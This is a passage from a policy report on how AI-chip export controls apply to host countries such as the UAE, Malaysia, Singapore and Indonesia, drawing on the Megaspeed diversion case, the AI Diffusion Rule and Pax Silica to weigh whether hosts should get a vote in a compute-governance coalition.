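Monitoring would require more from the host. American operators can report large training runs on their own clusters, and the United States could demand the same from G42 when it renews the company's approval. The government agencies would be harder to monitor, because they can now buy chips without a license and no company has to report how chips in a ministry building are used.

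The Emirates' strongest claim to be a necessary member would be in verification, because a rival government's inspectors would want to visit military sites as well as the campus. The Emirates would host these inspectors within range of Iranian drones, at data centers that American companies operate and may not want Chinese or Russian officials to see, so the coalition would need both Abu Dhabi and Washington to agree to every visit.

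## Malaysia and its neighbors

Malaysia became a large host state without a negotiated deal like the Emirati one. American and Chinese companies built data centers there because it was cheaper than Singapore. The Malaysian government didn't have $1.4 trillion to promise or a war to join, so Malaysia is probably a better guide than the Emirates to what an ordinary host can get.

### Why Johor grew

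Only a narrow strait separates Johor from Singapore, a small city-state where data centers are expensive to build. Companies that wanted to be near Singapore found cheap land and electricity in Johor, according to Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia’s Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*. Thailand might have attracted more of these companies, but it has had political upheaval for nearly two decades. By September 2025, Malaysia had more than two-thirds of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets.

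American companies (Microsoft, Amazon and Google) and Chinese companies (Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba) set up data centers in Malaysia. In a three-year plan published in 2021, the Chinese government called on data-center companies to expand abroad, especially in countries that, like Malaysia, had joined its Belt and Road development program. American chip controls then gave Chinese developers another reason to rent there.

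Data centers grew from 0.4 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in 2021 to 43.9 percent in the first half of 2026, or 95.8 billion ringgit (about $23 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Data-center approvals for the first nine months of 2026 totaled 123.5 billion ringgit, so only about 28 billion came from July to September, roughly a fifth of all investment approved in those months. Approvals vary a lot from quarter to quarter, but the boom may have been slowing before the United States changed its rules.

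### How large the sector is

The figures for Malaysia's data-center capacity differ by a factor of almost 17 because they measure different things. The project counts and secured power in the table come from The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), and the maximum demand comes from The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

| Measure | Figure | What it covers |
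|---|---|---|
| Projects | 117 approved, 55 operating | Data centers of any size and purpose |
| Live capacity | About 1.4 gigawatts | Apparently what customers can use now |
| Secured power | 12.3 gigawatts | Planned capacity with an electricity supply |
| Maximum demand | About 23.5 gigawatts | What all 117 projects could draw |

The maximum demand is well above the 15.7 gigawatts of computing power in Epoch AI's whole database, but the live capacity is only about 6 percent of it. Operators may never build some of the rest. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that companies sign up for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, and reserve half of that capacity for Chinese clients. The government plans to charge companies for contracted electricity they do not use, which should discourage them from signing up for more than they need.

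Industry sources estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. The government has not collected the information needed to check this. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with what several industry and government sources say about ByteDance, which is that it leases about 90 percent of the computing capacity in Johor, where roughly 60 percent of the country's data centers are located. If the sites were all the same size, ByteDance alone would have 54 percent of the national total, which is more than the estimated Chinese half even before counting Alibaba or Tencent.

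A source familiar with DayOne, the Singapore-based company behind the large Nusajaya site, gave a lower figure. The source said that TikTok accounted for less than 40 percent of DayOne's 2.3 gigawatts of bookings and used ordinary processors there instead of AI chips. Four of DayOne's five largest customers were from outside Asia, including Oracle. But ChinaTalk reports that Oracle runs a ByteDance cluster in Johor, so capacity booked by an American customer may still serve a Chinese company.

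### What Malaysian officials could see

Until November 2026, Malaysian controls on AI chips applied mainly when the chips left the country, and importers needed no license. Since July 2025, rules tied to the Strategic Trade Act 2010 have required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through it. Malaysia introduced this requirement after pressure from Washington, according to a Reuters report on bdnews24 (2026).

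The permits did not address remote access. In The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*, the investment bank MIDF predicted "zero impact" on data centers that kept their chips in Malaysia and hoped the rule would placate the United States. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese engineers were carrying hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centers to train models on restricted chips. *Beyond the Matrix*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes that episode to the region's weak oversight.

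Data centers also had no duty to disclose their end users. In late November 2026, operators had still not given the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) any details about their customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable, because most operators had signed confidentiality agreements. Colocation companies, which provide space, power and cooling for other people's servers, may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

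On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia was preparing a law to make data centers disclose their location, operator, electricity use and GPU imports. They would also have to name their hyperscale customers (very large cloud and internet companies). A broader data-center bill is due in parliament in 2027.

The disclosure law would cover only GPUs under American export controls. That is enough to deny restricted buyers American chips, but it would leave a serious gap for monitoring, because an operator could fill a building with Huawei chips and report none of them. The rule on customers may also be too narrow. If a colocation company names the cloud company that rents its space, officials still do not know who rents the cloud company's chips.

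Electricity records might expose a fake data center but miss a real one that has lost a fifth of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that chips rarely draw exactly their rated power. Suppose a company imports 10,000 B200s, rated at 1,000 watts each, and secretly ships 2,000 of them abroad. The remaining 8,000 draw 8 megawatts at full power, the same as all 10,000 at 80 percent, so an official with only the meter reading could not tell the difference. If the company shipped all of the chips abroad, the meter would show almost nothing. Detecting the smaller diversion would take a count on site, and Johari has not specified whether the law will provide for inspections or require serial numbers.

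He has acknowledged the problem. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers so they could import GPUs legally, and had then shipped them abroad.

### Megaspeed's structure

The most important test of cooperation so far is the case of Megaspeed International, a Singaporean cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. According to Bloomberg reports cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, it became the largest buyer of NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia, and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware by November 2025. At the price implied by ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani, that would buy about 66,000 B200s, or roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. The actual number depends on which models Megaspeed bought.

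Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States. The Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix imported its own servers and rented space for them in other companies' data centers. In June 2024 it pledged computer equipment and intellectual property as security to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company that Alibaba owns. The pledge was still active in November 2026, according to corporate records obtained for The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

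Culper Research, a short seller that stood to profit if NVIDIA's shares fell, alleged that Alibaba might have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. The pledge is good evidence of a financial connection between the companies, but it does not show how much money was transferred or what the money bought.

### Two accounts of where the chips went

In one account, the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them remotely. The New York Times, as summarised in *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, cited five people familiar with the arrangement and reported that Speedmatrix operated chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. Alibaba would commit to becoming a customer, and Megaspeed would use that commitment to raise money for the chips. Data travelled by cable from Malaysia to Singapore and then under the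 sea to China. The intelligence firm Infrawatch also found systems with Alibaba's name connected to YTL's network at the site.

As in the INF Tech rental in Indonesia, the customer was in place before the hardware was. If Alibaba used more than half of the computing power, BIS would presumably argue that the shipments required a license under its October 2023 rule.

In the other account, the chips ended up in China. Investigators in Singapore suspect that "some or all" of the servers sent to Malaysia went on to China, according to a source in CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months* (2026). An unnamed Indonesian official alleged in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) that most of Megaspeed's hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly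 by private jet.

Both accounts could be partly true, since Megaspeed bought enough hardware for both a rental business and a smuggling operation. The companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its GPUs. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips, and plans to contest its blacklisting, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that there was no indication that chips linked to the case had left Malaysia.

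YTL called it "completely untrue" that its data centers had helped transfer NVIDIA chips to Chinese customers, and said it provided only space, power, cooling and connectivity. A landlord could honestly say this even if its tenant were renting the chips to Alibaba, so the denial does not settle whether Chinese customers had remote access to the chips.

An inspection could settle much of this if it took place before Speedmatrix moved out. The 66,000 B200s in the estimate above would need more than 100 megawatts, which would be hard to hide or fake. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough for about 9,600 chips like the GB300. Officials could count the servers there and at its other sites, compare the serial numbers with import records and see how many were missing.

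### What each government knew

The US Commerce Department began to investigate Megaspeed in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its records of sales to the company in May 2025. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, without a foreign request, and learned of the American interest only when officers from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security checked on Megaspeed's shipments in Singapore in June, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026).

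The Singapore police wanted to know whether servers declared for Malaysia had ended up elsewhere. In July 2025 they asked the US authorities to help them get the records they needed from the American supplier Supermicro. They repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September, but Singapore says it has received only limited information or assistance. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations, but they are still investigating the company.

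Supermicro replied that it had cooperated with Singapore and that Megaspeed had never been its customer, according to RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026). If Megaspeed bought the servers through a reseller, Supermicro could be right that Megaspeed was never its customer and still have the records Singapore wants.

The United States had more success when it made the request. In early 2026, Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They reportedly found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs. Yet shipping records reviewed by Reuters show that the subsidiary imported NVIDIA hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026 (NDTV, *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit*, 2026). The suppliers included a subsidiary of the server maker Gigabyte.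 If some of these shipments came after June 2025, NVIDIA's own ban had not stopped server makers from selling to Megaspeed.

Malaysia seems to have investigated the least, although it was the declared destination of the servers in Singapore's inquiry. On 10 November 2026 Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because he had neither credible evidence nor a formal request from a foreign authority. Two days later he said of companies that buy GPUs for their own data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". On 13 November MITI said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country, and stressed that it had not cleared anyone.

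The governments also disagree about who asked whom for information. Singapore says it asked the United States "and other destination jurisdictions", which should include Malaysia, but Anwar said that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Perhaps Singapore asked informally, or the request went to an agency that did not tell the prime minister. Singapore's police had been trying for over a year to trace servers into Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade minister saw nothing to investigate.

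### The blacklist of 24 November

On 24 November, Asian time, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List over a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, and Apex are in Singapore. BIS listed Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, and the seventh company is Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary. Suppliers now need a license to sell these companies anything covered by the American export regulations, which BIS will probably refuse.

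MITI replied that PT Megaspeed International was not a Malaysian company, and The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Megaspeed also has a Malaysian subsidiary, Megaspeed International Sdn Bhd, so BIS may have confused the two. An official at Malaysia's company registry could have spotted such a mistake in minutes.

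Experts also disagreed about how much the listing covered. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, Chris McGuire noticed that the listing lacked the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made items that contain American technology. BIS answered that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

The listing affected landlords immediately. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority, a government agency, prepared to advise all data-center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. DayOne began contacting its lenders the same day and told them it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had already removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February.

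DayOne is a colocation company that buys no chips, so it has little to fear directly from a chip supplier. But it hopes to sell shares in the United States and needs to convince investors that it has no ties to Megaspeed. American banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian site also tightened their loan documents. Supplier states with large financial markets can therefore put pressure on companies that do not need more chips, which should raise the share of computing power those states can cut off without the host state's cooperation.

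However, ending a lease does not determine what happens to the chips. Speedmatrix will have to remove its servers from DayOne's building, and some could easily go missing during the move. The United States can refuse to license a sale, but Malaysian police and customs officers are the ones who could monitor the trucks carrying the servers.

### Malaysia's response to the November rule

Malaysian ministers did not fight the November 2026 rule. Johari told data-center operators on 18 November to follow American rules or not operate in Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg a week later, "We will comply." He expected the two governments to find common ground in their talks.

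In practice, complying has been harder. MITI had not sent operators an official notice by late November because it was still asking Washington to explain the rule. Johari wanted to know whether the rule covered data-center services provided to third parties. YTL believes the rule does not affect colocation, which is probably right for a company that provides only space and power. But YTL is also one of NVIDIA's cloud partners, and any computing service YTL itself sells could be covered.

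The cost to Malaysia's economy looks manageable. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centers are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. The economy grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so most Malaysians would hardly notice the difference.

YTL Power, which owns YTL's data centers, lost an eighth of its market value, about $1.3 billion, in the week the Megaspeed reports spread. Bankers told The Straits Times that about half of the financing deals for new data centers in Malaysia had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. One of them said, "The moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you."

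American operators should gain, because they are exempt from the license requirement for chips going to Malaysia. Kenanga Investment Bank expects demand to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. It expects little damage to the builders it follows, because they work mainly for companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

This helps explain why Malaysia gave in so easily. If American companies take the space that Chinese tenants leave, Malaysia keeps most of the construction work and electricity sales. Its government also has a wider relationship with the United States to protect. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved about 60 billion ringgit of American investment across all industries, more than from any other foreign country, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore.

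David Black, whose firm BlackBox Research has worked in the AI sector, warned that a total ban on chip exports would push America's partners "into Beijing's embrace". The November rule is not a total ban, and China does not yet have many good chips to offer those partners. But the risk would grow if licenses for Malaysian companies took years, or if the United States approved only American companies.

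### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

Malaysia's neighbors have different kinds of control over the trade:

| Host | Part in the trade | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Most of the region's new data centers | Export permits, advice to exclude listed companies, a planned disclosure law |
| Singapore | Company headquarters and the purchase and transit of servers | Its own investigation, and fraud charges in a separate case |
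| Indonesia | Some rentals, with much larger sites planned | A police raid at the FBI's request |
| Thailand | American and Chinese investment | Little public information |

Singapore has the strictest police, but they don't enforce other countries' export controls. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026), the minister told parliament that Singapore enforces only its own laws. It can still punish a buyer who lies to a supplier. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) describes allegations that a man falsely told Supermicro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it was buying and lease them to others.

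In such a case, Singapore can use its fraud law against a buyer who lies when an American seller asks about the end user. But a company that openly bought servers to rent to Alibaba would have deceived nobody, so the police would need some other offence to charge it with.

Singapore belongs to the American-led Pax Silica but is one of the five countries that need licenses for chips. It has now received the same treatment as Malaysia, despite investigating Megaspeed much earlier.

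Indonesia could become a far larger host. On Batam, an island near Singapore, DayOne and the Australian company Firmus plan a 360-megawatt campus with up to 170,000 GPUs, due to start operating in 2027. If these were all B200s, they would equal almost 390,000 H100s in computing power. DayOne could in principle move customers from Johor to Batam without losing them to a competitor.

Thailand is harder to judge because there is little evidence about how many restricted buyers rent chips there. Google committed $1 billion to a data center in the country in 2024, and Megaspeed had a Thai subsidiary.

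There is no good evidence yet that the November rule has moved demand from one of these hosts to another. By early December it had been in force for less than three weeks, and a tenant with thousands of chips might wait about two years for a new site. Moving to a neighboring country would not help an operator get new chips, because the same license requirement applies in all four countries. The clearest earlier shift, from Singapore to Johor, happened mainly because of cost.

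So far the rule seems to have delayed projects more than it has moved them. DayOne and Firmus have paused their share offerings, and the data-center company AirTrunk has postponed a $1.5 billion fundraising in Singapore. The former project manager thought up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". If he is right, Chinese customers will have to find much of the capacity they want outside the region or go without it.

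Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, wants the countries of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to coordinate their response and negotiate with Washington. They would have much more leverage together, but ASEAN has no record of making binding rules on AI. CSIS notes that ASEAN's guide to AI governance is voluntary, in line with its policy of not interfering in members' affairs. ASEAN's members also did not manage to combine what they knew about Megaspeed.

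### What pressure achieved

Malaysia's importance to a coalition trying to deny computing power to restricted buyers depends on how much those buyers can use there. Together, the earlier estimates from ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress imply that Chinese labs rent about 900,000 H100-equivalents in Southeast Asia. Suppose 600,000 of these are in Malaysia and the coalition can tolerate 100,000 remaining available there. The coalition could manage without Malaysia as a member if other members could cut off the other 500,000, or 83 percent of the Malaysian total.

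That seems possible because American operators have to obey Washington, and many of the others want more chips, American loans or American shareholders. The result is uncertain because nobody has published a list of the operators and their Chinese tenants, and because a few large operators with no plans to expand could keep the total above the limit.

Pressure has also led Malaysia's government to act without a seat in any coalition. It introduced export permits in 2025, promised to follow the November rule, moved against the listed companies within a day and started work on a disclosure law. For denial, a seat would probably have added little in November 2026.

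The United States was already investigating Megaspeed in 2024, while the company was importing chips. Malaysian customs officers could have started counting those chips then if somebody had given them a reason to. But Malaysia had no law requiring operators to disclose their customers, and two years later its trade minister was still waiting for a formal request. A government under pressure tends to do what others ask and has little incentive to look for problems they have not mentioned.

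A seat would not necessarily have fixed this. Singapore belongs to an American-led group and still could not get the records it wanted, and the Justice Department may withhold evidence from close partners while it prepares a prosecution. Governments had no duty to answer requests for records within a fixed time, and they could agree to one without giving each other a vote on chip rules.

Pressure has achieved even less on monitoring and verification. Malaysia has no system for reporting large training runs, its planned law would not cover chips outside American controls, and it has not committed to regular inspections. Its ties with both China and the United States could make Malaysian inspectors useful to a coalition, since Beijing might trust them more readily than American ones. But Beijing would have less reason to trust them if Malaysia had simply promised Washington to comply.

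## What a seat would give and cost

The fourth premise holds that a host will cooperate only if it has a say in the rules. Malaysia promised to follow the November 2026 rule without getting a seat. If every host did the same, whatever the goal, the premise would be false. But a supplier state has options between giving orders and offering a vote, and governments have already tried several of them.

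### Five ways to bring a host in

| Arrangement | What the host promises | What it gets | Who checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of sale | Nothing; its companies accept the terms | Chips for those companies | The supplier's government and the sellers | The companies stop buying |
| Assigned status | Usually nothing | Chips up to the limit for its group | The supplier's government | The supplier changes the list |
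| Bilateral deal | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Chips or licenses on agreed terms | Both governments, or the companies | Either side walks away |
| Common declaration | General aims | A place at the meetings | Usually nobody | The host stops attending |
| Full membership | To put common rules into its own law | A vote on the rules | The members, or inspectors they appoint | Formal withdrawal |

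The November rule is an example of conditions of sale. A host state signs no agreement that it could withdraw from, but it also has no duty to help when an operator ignores the rule.

No group of states yet votes on how people may use AI chips. The nearest model is probably the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and each state applies them through its own law. The arrangement works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block a new control.

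### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 assigned a status to every country:

- Eighteen partners, such as Japan, Taiwan and Germany, could buy as many chips as they wanted.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau, could expect a refusal.
- Everyone else, including Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates, faced a limit on the number of chips each country could import.

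*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, sets the limit at 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. BIS would normally approve licenses up to the limit and refuse them beyond it. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its limit by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with those of the United States.

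ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would have a TPP of about 1.3 billion. It would have used up Malaysia's ordinary allocation by itself, but not a doubled one.

Trusted companies could get chips outside the country limits. A company from a middle-tier country could apply to buy up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years for data centers in a particular country. Cloud providers from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single approval to build almost anywhere. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), they had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American providers also had to keep at least half in the United States.

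Because of these exceptions, a host country would have gained more by attracting one large American company than by signing and aligning its laws with Washington's. An American provider with 2 million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in Malaysia, while signing would have added only about 50,000 to the country's allocation.

The rule also tried to control how the chips were used. Before receiving chips without a license, companies in partner countries had to certify that they would not rent them to companies from elsewhere to train the largest closed models unless BIS agreed. BIS would have relied on the companies' word for much of this.

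Industry and foreign governments objected to the rule. *Policy Highlights, Week of January 13, 2025* (Makaryan, 2025) reports that Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, saw it as a threat to American leadership in AI. A European Commission spokesman said all EU countries should be able to buy chips without limits, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The rule would have divided the EU's single market, because only 10 of the 27 EU members were among the 18 partners.

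Singapore's problem was more practical. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), a minister told parliament that about 150 countries were in the middle tier and that the United States had not said what a country had to do to move up. A tier system is a poor incentive if countries don't know how to reach a higher tier.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Eighteen months later, BIS imposed a license requirement specifically on Singapore and four other countries. Since BIS never enforced the tiers, nobody knows whether they would have made hosts more cooperative.

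### Bilateral deals and the American AI Exports Program

Bilateral deals can be much more specific. The Emirati agreement exchanged investment and security promises for chips, and one part of the wider partnership has an enforcement mechanism. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes the "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that accompanied Microsoft's investment in G42. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, negotiated with input from both governments. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

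The companies therefore check their own compliance, at least at first, and the Emirati government has no obligations under the contract. The contract also seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no equivalent agreement for the Stargate campus or for two large Saudi projects.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, does not seem to fill this gap. Under the order, groups of American companies propose packages of chips, models, software and security measures for foreign markets, and the government helps the selected groups, for example with financing. The companies must obey existing export controls. The order imposes no new duties on host governments, although a license or contract for a particular package could. Chavez reads the order as favoring enforceable oversight but concedes that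 the mechanisms for it are still missing.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica includes both supplier and host states, so it resembles the coalition in question more than a bilateral deal does. But its purpose is to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and models, and to make its members less dependent on China.

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025 (AsiaOne, *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*). Qatar signed on 12 January 2026 and the United Arab Emirates three days later. The European Union joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

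Counts of the membership differ. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven states, presumably from before the June summit. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine new parties at the summit, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten new countries. The total is probably about twenty, or slightly more if others joined between the Atlantic Council's count and the summit.

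The declaration does not bind any of them on chip use. Its signatories "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "intend", according to the full text reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. They set no limit on training and promise no inspections, and the declaration has no voting procedure, penalties or rules for leaving. Singapore's government calls it "non-binding" in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI’s response to PQ on Singapore’s Involvement in the Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

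In one sentence, the signatories say they want data centers to be free from the control of countries or entities of concern. This comes close to covering rentals, but a Chinese tenant does not normally control the building. Datasection, a Japanese company, owns the chips near Osaka that Tencent reportedly uses, so Japan could sign this sentence in good faith without ending that rental.

Varghese (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that members get preferred access to advanced chips. In the coalition's text, however, members promise only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology, and advanced chips in Qatar still require a license, whoever installs them. The Emirates got better treatment in July 2026, but the rule that granted it credited their part in the war. They also have a separate AI Acceleration Partnership with the United States. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of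 state who leads Pax Silica, praised that partnership in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

A second declaration, published in June 2026, may make strict rules harder to agree on. MLex reports that nearly three dozen countries signed it and committed to policies that favor growth over strict AI regulation. A coalition that wanted to cap training runs would have to persuade many of these governments to change direction.

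### Singapore as partner and diversion risk

Eleven months after Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, BIS named it as a country with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. About two weeks later, on 1 December 2026, Helberg said he wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*.

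Both assessments could be right, because companies buy far more chips through Singapore than they run there. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* cites figures from 2025 that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of NVIDIA's revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips ended up in use there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government knew exactly how data centers in Singapore deployed those chips.

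Most of the risk therefore probably comes from Singaporean companies that buy chips for use elsewhere. But the license requirement depends on the destination, so listing Singapore covers the chips that the government says it already tracks. Servers that a Singaporean company orders for Johor would need a license even if Singapore were not on the list.

Signing the declaration did not protect Singapore from the listing or change its policy of leaving other countries to enforce their own export controls. Some of Singapore's best cooperation, its help with the American check on Megaspeed, came six months before Pax Silica existed.

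Singapore offered more after the listing. CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* reports that Wong wanted to share information and find a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement". His deputy, Gan Kim Yong, said the government was reviewing its own regulation and monitoring. The timing suggests that pressure achieved more than membership had, although the Megaspeed scandal broke at about the same time and may have prompted some of this. Wong's offer would leave enforcement of the US rules to American officials.

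Membership did not oblige the United States to share information either. In April 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said Washington had not approached it with information about any Singaporean link to a recent US indictment over the diversion of AI technology. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen concludes that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even at its partners' expense.

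This is partly because Singapore was dealing with different parts of the American government. The State Department runs Pax Silica, but BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, and the FBI and the Justice Department hold much of the evidence. Helberg praised Singapore's work with the State Department and referred questions about ongoing investigations to the other departments. A seat would be worth much more to a host if it also bound the agencies that issue licenses and hold the evidence.

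### The case for giving hosts a seat

Local enforcement is probably the best reason to give a host state a seat. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Oral reply to SQ 18 Feb 2025* (2025), Singapore's foreign minister said the Strategic Goods (Control) Act gives effect to multilateral export-control regimes. Singapore's control list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement and three similar regimes, and its customs service enforces the list with criminal penalties, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*. If a coalition adopted common rules on chips, Singapore could add them to a system its officers already use. That would help with operators that don't need any more American chips.

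But Singapore enforces the four groups' lists without belonging to any of them, so its example is better evidence for common rules than for giving hosts a seat. Other governments may be less willing to enforce rules they had no part in writing.

A seat might also give the coalition better information. Host officials who helped design a reporting system would know what to look for and might investigate before a foreign government asked. The evidence for this is mixed, since Singapore opened its Megaspeed investigation unprompted, long before it joined Pax Silica.

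Legitimacy could matter to companies as well as governments. Okun and Viterale note in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that in May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies implementing American restrictions on Huawei chips could violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A data center in Johor that dropped a Chinese tenant under Malaysian law could at least say it was obeying local law. Beijing might then retaliate against Malaysia instead, so a seat would move some of the risk from companies to the host government.

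Finally, hosts with a seat might have less reason to buy Chinese chips. Hindustan Times' *South-East Asia makes an AI power grab* reported in July 2025 that Huawei had begun selling its Ascend chips in South-East Asia and the Middle East. Visiting Beijing the month before, Wong had warned that restrictions push other countries to find alternatives. The argument is reasonable, but a reliable chip supply would probably do more than a vote to keep hosts from buying elsewhere, and a bilateral deal can promise that supply.

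### The case against

More members make agreement harder, especially if each has a veto. Suppose that each government has a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposed rule and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is:

- with seven members, 0.95^7 ≈ 70 percent;
- with twenty members, 0.95^20 ≈ 36 percent.

Real governments bargain, so a coalition would more often weaken a rule than abandon it. A host that earns money from Chinese tenants might accept a ban on large rentals only if the threshold were fifty times higher than the American one. Majority voting would take away the host's veto, but an outvoted host could still enforce the rule badly.

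Hosts may also join rival groups. In September 2026 Singapore was considering an invitation to China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to *MDDI's Response to PQ on Singapore's Position* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The minister saw little point in comparing the organisation one-to-one with Pax Silica and said that Singapore judged each initiative by Singapore's interests. This policy is sensible for a small trading state, but it would worry a coalition that shared the names of suspicious companies or its inspectors' methods with its members. Such ties might help with verification, however, as they might in Malaysia's case.

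The strongest objection to giving host states a seat is that some are autocracies. With a vote, the Emirates or Saudi Arabia could oppose inspections of data centers that their security services use, and could trade their support for other rules for more chips. Leaving them out would stop them from writing exemptions for themselves into the common rules, though they would keep the chips they already have. Chavez hopes that American partnerships in the Gulf can spread transparency and accountability through the infrastructure. That seems optimistic, since the terms of the best-developed agreement are secret.

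### Common duties and a limited vote

A coalition could get some of the benefits of seats at a lower cost if it gave every host the same duties and a vote only on matters of use. Supplier states would still decide which chips to sell and to whom. In return for a predictable supply, each host would accept three duties:

- Make data centers register their advanced chips by serial number, whoever designed them, and name the customers who actually use them.
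- Admit inspectors at short notice and let them choose which servers to examine, including in government data centers.
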